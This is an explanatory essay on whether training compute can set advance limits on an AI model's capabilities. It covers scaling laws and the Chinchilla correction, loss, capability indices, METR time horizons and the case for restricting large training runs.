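# Can training compute tell us the limits of what a large AI model will be able to do?

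## The argument and the terms it uses

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, plan their work around this number. They can forecast fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model's prediction of text, but it is harder to forecast what else the model will be able to do. Suppose a developer plans a run ten times larger than any before it. Can anyone show beforehand that the resulting model will stay below a given level of ability, such as being able to replace the best human AI researchers?

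Developers are now preparing very large training runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that in late November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing the worry that AI systems may come to improve themselves. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

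Some writers on AI risk argue that nobody can guarantee in advance the limits of what a large AI model will be able to do, so developers should hold back from large training runs. Their argument moves from computing hardware to text prediction, then to particular abilities, and finally to general intelligence. Stating it precisely requires a few terms.

### How developers make and use a language model

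A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input text to produce an output. The parameters start random. Training gradually changes them until the outputs become useful, and it has two main stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer's computers run the model over a huge body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the computers adjust its parameters to make the token that actually follows more likely. The hope, as Greene (2026) puts it in *Compression and Intelligence*, is that the regularities a model learns this way will help it predict text it was not trained on. The model learns the rules of grammar and the facts of chemistry to the extent that they help it predict the next token, without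 anyone writing them in. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, regards this process as the source of most of what modern AI can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the field's many other techniques mostly amount to "harnessing" the intelligence it produces.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its data. Developers therefore add a second stage, reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes many attempts at a task, and a scoring procedure grades them, using automatic checks for software, an answer key for a mathematics problem, or a rating for a conversation. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*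 (2026) that what models learn at this stage includes solving science problems, writing code, and behaving as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

Models also learn in this stage to reason at length before they answer. In mid-2023, a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made OpenAI researchers confident they could scale up such training. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that the training unlocked pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out on its way to an answer.

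Run-time compute is the computation that a finished model uses while it works on a task, and it is not included in a count of training operations. It can vary a great deal, because a model can reply at once or write thousands of tokens of reasoning, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) announced a product that replies quickly to some questions and reasons for longer about others, along with a version with extended reasoning for Pro subscribers. The same trained model may fail a problem with a little run-time compute and solve it with a lot.

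### Counting the operations

The unit of the count is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for decimals. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS, for operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.) For pretraining, a short rule gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes for each parameter and each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and computing how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

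Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used this rule, which they credit to earlier work by Kaplan and others. Their own model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters, and they trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need almost nineteen years for this, and a thousand such chips about a week.

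Other published figures for the same run differ slightly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Chinchilla at 5.63 × 10^23 FLOP, because it counts 1.34 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues set out to match the budget of an older model, Gopher, which they put at 5.76 × 10^23. Differences of a few per cent don't matter in a debate about factors of ten. More importantly, the rule covers only pretraining, so calculating the full training compute of a recent model means adding the operations used for RL. Some newer designs also use only part of their parameters on each token, and for these the rule should count only the parameters used.

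A training run that is "ten times larger" uses ten times as many FLOP, but the model doesn't necessarily have ten times as many parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer gets the best results by increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. A developer who does this with ten times the compute would train a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters on about 3.2 times as much text.

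### Loss

Loss is a pretrained model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. Suppose two models read "She poured the tea into the" and then predict the next four words, "cup and sat down", one at a time, each time with the correct earlier words in view. The error on each word depends on the probability the model gave to the correct word. This error is the word's surprisal, which Greene gives in bits as minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. A probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits and 1/8 gives 3.

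| Actual next word | Weaker model: probability | Surprisal | Stronger model: probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| and | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| sat | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| down | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Average (the loss) | | 2 bits | | 1.25 bits |

A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave every actual next word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach that on real text because writers often have several good ways to continue.

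Researchers also call the loss "cross-entropy", the technical term for average surprisal, or "log-perplexity". "Perplexity" is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so the weaker model in the table has a perplexity of 4, which means that on average it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Each number can be calculated from the other, and Pachocki treats them as equivalent. The numerical value of the loss depends on the test text, how a developer splits text into tokens, and the base of the logarithm, so figures from different companies are not directly comparable.

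### Trends, forecasts and bounds

Three kinds of statement about a future model are easy to confuse. A trend is a line through past results, extended into the future. A forecast with error bars adds a range and a probability, such as a 90 per cent chance that the next model's loss will fall between two values. It allows for some misses, in this case one in ten, and usually assumes that whatever produced the past results will continue. A bound is a justified statement, made before training, that a model will not exceed a stated level of ability. The justification must show that anything higher is ruled out, or so improbable that one can safely ignore it. Tests on the finished model cannot supply a bound, however good they are, because they come after training.

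Loss recently fell faster than its past trend, which shows that the trend was not a bound. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of models it had trained since GPT-3.5 (2022), measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes these figures using two fitted straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Someone who had drawn the first line at the end of 2025 would have described the previous three years correctly but underestimated progress over the next nine months. If the aim is to keep models below a limit, underestimating progress is a more serious error than overestimating it.

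It is uncertain how sharp the bend is. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that it may be an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks is unlikely but does not rule out. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small. The figures plot loss over time, so they mix the effects of larger runs and better methods. They are therefore not evidence against a forecast of loss from compute for a single method.

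A forecast of an average can be excellent and still put no useful ceiling on the individual case. A company that insures 100,000 homes may know from experience that claims will come to about $500 per household next year, give or take $25. The company can set prices from that forecast, but it can learn almost nothing from it about the largest single claim. A fire that costs $2 million adds only $20 to the average, well within the margin of error, so the forecast can come true whether or not the fire happens. The company needs something other than the forecast to limit single claims, so it writes a maximum payout into the contract. That maximum is a bound, and it holds regardless of how many fires there were in earlier years.

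Loss is also an average over a very large number of tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, one token might be the answer to a hard problem. If a better model raises the probability of that token from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2, the surprisal at that point drops from 10 bits to 1, but the average loss over the text drops by only 0.009 bits per token. Predicting commas slightly better could produce the same change, so someone who knew in advance how much the loss would fall would not know which of the two improvements to expect.

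### The argument in six steps

With these terms in place, the case for holding back runs as follows.

1. Compute supports a forecast of loss only for a given method. As long as a developer keeps to one recipe, loss falls smoothly and predictably with more compute, data and parameters, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. A change of recipe changes the result. Chinchilla had the same compute budget as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data, and Hoffmann and colleagues found it better on a large range of tests.

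2. A forecast of loss does not reveal in advance which abilities will appear. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody predicted it from the smaller ones. When OpenAI published its loss figures, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would turn up at which value. Kaplan, whom Faisal quotes, holds that loss tends to set a floor under a model's capabilities and no ceiling.

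3. Test scores are an uncertain guide to general intelligence. Even someone who could forecast a model's results on every existing test, or its value on a capability index (one number that summarises the results of many tests), would still have to argue from there to work that no test covers.

4. Comparisons with brains and limits from theory do not close the gap. One might hope to show that a model needs at least as many operations as a human brain to match a human, or that mathematics or physics caps what a run of a given size can produce. The argument denies that anyone has a limit of this kind that is both well founded and low enough to be useful.

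5. So nobody can show before a much larger run that the result will be safe, where "safe" means that the model will stay below a stated level of ability.

6. So developers should refrain from such runs, or governments should limit them. The usual instrument is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The rule may require a developer to report the run, or it may forbid it.

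The first three steps deal with the links in a chain of inference, from compute to loss, from loss to abilities, and from measured abilities to general intelligence. Compute can set a limit on general intelligence through this chain only if every link holds, so the argument needs only one to fail. A limit derived from brains or from theory would not need the chain, so the argument has to rule out such limits separately. Step 5 concerns what people can show in advance, and it is compatible with the larger model turning out to be quite ordinary. Step 6 requires a further premise about who should bear the burden of proof and what would be lost by waiting.

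## General intelligence as a measured quantity

A developer who promises that a new model will stay below a stated level of ability has to define that ability. "General intelligence" has no agreed measure, and people use the phrase for at least three different things: average performance over every possible environment, a common factor behind many test scores, and the ability to get things done in the world. A limit on one of these does not necessarily limit the others.

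### Three notions of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known formal definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They picture an agent that acts in an environment, observes what happens and receives rewards. An environment can be anything that a computer program could generate, from a coin-guessing game to a simulated economy. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of its results:

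intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose that only three environments existed, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earns 0.8, 0.4 and 0 in them scores 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5. A second agent that earns the same in the first two and 0.8 in the third scores 0.6. Its score is only a fifth higher, even though it has mastered an environment in which the first agent can do nothing.

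This measure has a true zero, the score of an agent that never earns any reward, so "twice as intelligent" means exactly twice the weighted sum. The score is hard to obtain because no program can compute K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language used to write the shortest program, and Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that this choice makes the measure entirely subjective. Even from an exact score, a developer would learn little about any one ability. An environment as intricate as a research laboratory needs a very long program and so gets a tiny weight. An agent could go from useless to brilliant there while its total score hardly changed, just as one hard token hardly changes a model's average loss.

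The idea of a common factor comes from psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single number. The best known is IQ, which by convention has an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. A person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70, because the designers of the scale could equally have set the average at 0 or 500. To say that one person is twice as intelligent as another, we would need a score that meant no intelligence at all and a reason to think that every point adds the same amount.

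The case for holding back is about a system's power to get things done, for example, to replace the best human AI researchers. Many such outcomes have natural units, like dollars earned or days of work saved, and "twice as much" makes sense for any one of them. But the comparison holds only when the goal, time, tools, money and opposition are fixed. A company can double its software output by running twice as many copies of the same model, without making the model more intelligent. There is also no obvious unit for adding up outputs as different as software and vaccines. Money is a candidate, but prices depend on what buyers want.

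### How a capability index is built

Of the three notions, only the common factor has a widely used measure for AI models. A single test can distinguish models only within a narrow range of ability. The research group Epoch AI explains that models of different ability can all score 0 per cent on a hard test or 100 per cent on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined many tests into one scale, which Epoch AI now maintains as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

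They give each model one number, its ability. Each test gets two numbers: a difficulty, and a slope that determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A formula then predicts the score of any model on any test:

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. It stays near 0 when ability is far below difficulty, passes through 50 per cent when the two are equal, and levels off near 100 per cent when ability is far above difficulty. With a steeper slope, the curve rises over a narrower range of abilities.

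An invented example has two tests and four models. The easy test has difficulty 1 and slope 1, and the hard test has difficulty 3 and slope 2. The models have abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Model | Ability | Predicted score, easy test | Predicted score, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 73% | 12% |
| C | 3 | 88% | 50% |
| D | 4 | 95% | 88% |

Model B's score on the hard test is σ(2 × (2 − 3)) = σ(−2), or about 12 per cent. The models are evenly spaced in ability but not in score. Moving from B to C adds 15 percentage points on the easy test and 38 on the hard one.

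In practice researchers have only the scores and must estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes from them. Ho and colleagues start every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and a computer adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. They use 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of all possible pairings. The missing scores matter little if enough models have taken several tests, because those models link the tests to one another. Suppose a new model, E, has taken only the hard test and scored 73 per cent. Since σ(1) is 73 per cent, 2 × (ability − 3) must equal 1, which gives an ability of 3.5. A model F that scored 73 per cent on the easy test alone has an ability of 2. The index can rank E well above F even though they took different tests and got the same percentage.

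The resulting order broadly matches the experience of people who use the models. But it rests on the assumption that one number can capture a model's capabilities, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its ability value predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues also think their method probably overstates the difficulty of the newest and hardest tests, because few models do well on them yet and the data therefore come from the flat bottom of the curve.

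### Zero, unit and order

Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty in the table leaves all the predicted scores the same, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the scores the same, so the data cannot fix a zero or a unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 an ability of 2.65, about 1.7 times as much. If they had put the zero 1.5 units higher, the values would be 0.10 and 1.15, and GPT-5 would seem more than eleven times as able as GPT-4. The public index uses yet another scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

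Like the index, the Celsius scale has no natural zero, but going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Critics of scales like the index dispute that their equal steps are equal increases in the same way. They argue that the data support only an ordering of the models, and that the spacing between them comes from the logistic curve.

The invented models make this easy to see. Replace each ability by e raised to that ability, so that 1, 2, 3 and 4 become about 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6. Do the same with the difficulties, and replace the logistic formula by

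score = ability^slope / (ability^slope + difficulty^slope)

This formula predicts exactly the same percentages as before, so no test result could favour one version over the other. Yet in one version the models improve by equal steps, and in the other each is almost three times as able as the last. Any other rescaling that keeps the models in the same order would also work, if the curve were changed to match. Whether AI progress is "linear" or "exponential" on such an index therefore depends partly on the choice of formula. Ho and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 0.55 units a year, but even a steady rise would not show that each year's gain mattered as much as the one before.

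The best reply is to tie ability to something outside the tests that has its own zero and unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a later version of the procedure. METR assembled 228 software tasks and paid engineers to attempt them, typically about four attempts per task. It averaged the times of the successful attempts, ran each AI model on the tasks repeatedly, and fitted a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, which is about 4 minutes for GPT-4.

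The time horizon is measured in hours, a unit that doesn't depend on the choice of statistical curve, so "twice the horizon" has a definite meaning in the world. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability on their index predicts the logarithm of its time horizon, accounting for about 85 per cent of the variation among models they had held back from the fit. According to their formula, one extra unit of ability multiplies the horizon by about 40.

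The reply succeeds, but the scale now measures human time, and a task that takes people twice as long need not be twice as difficult. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than 2-minute tasks, whereas difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

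The objection is less serious for a bound than it first seems, because a claim such as "This model will not be more capable than GPT-5" only requires ranking the models. The distances between scores matter when someone tries to justify that claim before training by extending a past trend. A trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another, so extending it on each scale can give different predictions.

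### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

METR's figures show how quickly AI models can exceed the range that a test can measure. METR (2026) confirmed with a larger set of tasks that the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that guess much too conservative, because METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for the previous model.

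The 12-hour estimate had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. If a model completes nearly all of them, the results give little information about its limit. Longer tasks are expensive to build and to time. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no usable human timing for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead, and Cotra says that such guesses are more common among the long tasks.

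*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one engineer and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, so the trend can be sound even when the horizons themselves are doubtful, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep models below a given horizon.

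On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The revision includes much longer tasks, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish ones that take a person about a week. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

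METR also added work that no automatic check can grade. In one exercise, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Such tasks are hard to place on a scale of hours, because a model that works quickly and for a long time may still produce nothing of value. They also expose the older measurements' bias toward tasks a computer can check, which are the easiest to turn into tests and to use for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up in test results is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked this way.

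### Test scores and real work

If tests favour checkable tasks, models should do worse on ordinary work than their scores suggest. The writer Ramez Naam tried to measure this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) by comparing benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50, Naam found benchmark horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. A comparison with the best models available on September 1 gave ratios of 133 and 177.

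The larger ratios, 133 and 177, use a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, or about 1,600 minutes. Dividing by them gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the smaller ratios, 33 and 41, use the same internal figures, their benchmark horizons are between six and seven hours, so about three quarters of the 26.7 hours comes from switching to a stronger model on the benchmark side. The smaller ratios are therefore the fair ones. Naam calculated the horizons for both pairs from ECI values with a fitted line, rather than using horizons METR measured directly, and such a line magnifies errors. By the formula of Ho and colleagues, an error of 0.3 units in ability triples the horizon.

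OpenAI's data support a large gap, but its size depends on the standard of success. Naam draws on OpenAI's November post, *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes the company's measurements of how coding agents speed up its research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, which is close to a 50 per cent horizon of two to four hours. METR's figure of about a work week, taken as 40 hours at 50 per cent success, is ten to twenty times as long. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not refer to the same model, but it gives a smaller gap than Naam's ratios do.

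The stricter standard widens the gap partly because agents do much better on some kinds of real work than on others. They succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed on 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for the systems that run finished models. Some real tasks may also be impossible as specified, an objection that Naam discusses. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect worker would succeed on at most 75 per cent and so have no 80 per cent horizon.

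What a model can do also depends on human help. An earlier OpenAI post, from September and also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both this and OpenAI's other statement can be true, because the other is about agents working on their own.

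Google's evidence is consistent with Naam's conclusion but does not establish the number. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that people remain involved even where Google has automated some components. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tested six models on the organisation's own tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

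### From an index to a bound

All of this evidence shows models doing less at work than we would expect from their scores. That does not necessarily make a ceiling on the index a cautious limit on real ability. Even if a developer could prove that the next model will score no higher than 160, its real abilities might not fall well short of what we would expect from that score.

That inference fails for two reasons. First, the gap describes how models perform on average in today's workplaces, with today's tools and supervision. Better tools could narrow it without changing the index, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates vary with how testers run a model. Second, an average hides a model's strongest abilities. Two models with the same index value can differ widely in programming, and the stronger programmer may be the one that can break into a computer network.

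Reliability also matters less when an attacker can check the result and try again. A model that succeeds at such a task 2 per cent of the time falls far short of an 80 per cent standard, but if its attempts are independent, a hundred of them give an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. To infer a limit on what a model can do from a limit on its index value, a developer would have to show how well any model at that value could perform each dangerous task with the best available tools and as many attempts as someone is willing to pay for.

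## Predicting a model's error from its training compute

Researchers understand the link from compute to loss better than any other link in the chain. They have measured it across training runs in which the largest used about a hundred million times as much compute as the smallest.

### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss on text from the web. Loss followed a power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always reduced the loss by the same proportion, about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase.

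Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide compute between model size and training text. For ten times as much compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers followed this advice and trained ever larger models on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from the learning rate, which determines how far each step of training moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, so their measurements for short training lengths came from runs in which the rate was still high, which made training on less text look worse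 than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula that researchers now name after their model, Chinchilla:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants, chosen to match the measured losses.

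- E is the floor, the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor of the text.
- A / N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters. With α = 0.34, doubling the parameters cuts this term by about 21 per cent.
- B / D^β is the extra loss that comes from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. With β = 0.28, doubling the tokens cuts it by about 18 per cent.

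The constants published in 2022 were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They give the loss in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms and equal to about 1.44 bits. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 about 2,520, so

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / 4,870 + 410.7 / 2,520 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by ten would take a hundred times the compute. The predicted loss would fall to about 1.81, and the perplexity would fall from about 6.9 to 6.1.

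These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. The original constants described those runs badly. One of the lead authors of the Chinchilla work confirmed the reason. The program that searched for the best constants had averaged the errors over all the runs when it should have added them up, and the resulting numbers were so small that the search stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published fit worse still. The corrected formula is

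loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

| Constants | Parameters and tokens | Floor | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Original | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.690 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Corrected | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Corrected | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.817 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

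The original and corrected formulas differ by about 2 per cent at Chinchilla's size and by 4 per cent for the larger run. They also differ on where the remaining error comes from. With the original constants, Chinchilla's data term is twice its parameter term, which suggests that the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. The original formula gives about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, which their other two methods supported. The corrected formula also gives about 20, so the correction removed the contradiction without changing their main advice.

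However, the estimates were less certain than first reported. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported that one exponent lay between 0.454 and 0.455, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require more than 600,000 training runs. The realistic range is about fifty times as wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data again with a more precise method and reached the same conclusions on both points.

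The two formulas also disagree about what loss is achievable. The original constants predict that the larger run, with a hundred times the compute, would reach a loss of 1.814. That is slightly below 1.817, the corrected formula's floor for loss however much compute is used. The difference is well within the margin of error, since the corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03, but that margin is large compared with the total predicted gain of about 0.1.

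### Forecasts tested on larger runs

A formula that fits old runs is useful to a developer only if it also predicts new ones. The best-known test is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted the formula

loss = a × C^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the floor. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began and used no partial results from that run. It measured loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast. (OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on part of a coding test.) Nobody outside the company could repeat the exercise, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data, training method or compute.

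Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the public page of one model in the Delphi series, describes an open forecast that the Marin team registered before training the largest model in the series. That model has 25 billion parameters and took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The team predicted its final loss to within 0.2 per cent from runs 300 times smaller. For comparison, the original Chinchilla formula predicts that ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower its loss by about 4 per cent.

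*Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods of forecasting loss on seven of the larger Delphi runs. The Marin team's forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs missed by 0.149. That error is larger than the entire gain of about 0.12 nats that the original formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. The comparison is rough because the test texts differ, but it suggests that accurate forecasts of loss depend on the forecaster's care as well as on the regularity of the data.

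### What the formula holds fixed

All these forecasts apply to a series of runs that share a method, including the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Because the loss per token depends on the tokenizer, Kaplan and colleagues said the exact values of some of their constants have no fundamental meaning.

The predicted error also depends on the data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) fits a separate error floor for each combination of training text and test text, since a model trained on one collection may never predict another perfectly, however large it becomes. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar rules for dividing a compute budget when they trained on web pages and on computer code, but only for models that see each piece of text once. A developer who runs out of new text and repeats the old is using the formula outside the conditions it was fitted under.

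Some design choices make surprisingly little difference. Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40, holding the number of parameters constant, and the loss hardly changed. That result covers only variations on the transformer, the architecture that nearly all large language models use, and not architectures that nobody has tried. But even an ordinary setting, such as the learning-rate schedule, can change the scaling law and the advice that follows from it.

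A developer planning a single run can manage these conditions by choosing a method, testing it at small scale and keeping it for the large run, as OpenAI and the Marin team did. The conditions are a bigger problem for a regulator who wants to know what any developer could achieve with 10^27 FLOP. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, point out that a new recipe or architecture could raise the test scores attainable with a fixed amount of compute, and that their fitted limits would then need updating. Such a change could also lower the loss attainable with that compute, and predictions of loss would then need updating too.

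### Why the law is a fit and not a theorem

Researchers found the Chinchilla formula by choosing a plausible shape and adjusting its constants to the data, rather than deriving it from established principles. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their own scaling laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them. They hoped for a theory that would explain scaling laws as statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of gases. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) is one attempt, which starts from how much each additional earlier token narrows down the next one. But it assumes that training brings the model's probabilities close to the true ones, and developers want to know, among other things, whether that will happen in a particular large run.

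Other formulas fit as well or better. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted two formulas to the Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and tested them on the larger ones. The power law's predictions were off by 1.34 per cent on average, and those of a differently shaped curve by 0.79 per cent. *Skaling* (2026), which combines features of the 2020 and 2022 formulas, also predicts larger runs more accurately than the Chinchilla version in most of its tests. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a slight bend in their data, so a line through their smallest runs gave a different prediction from a line through their largest.

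Even after a researcher has chosen a formula, several sets of constants may fit the data well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs by the standard procedure. They then looked for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest run's compute. For a given loss, the compute predicted by the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of at least 14, and in one case 146. Part of this gap arose because the standard procedure had not found the best constants, and a more thorough search usually narrowed it. But in an artificial example, two curves that both came within 1 per cent of the best fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

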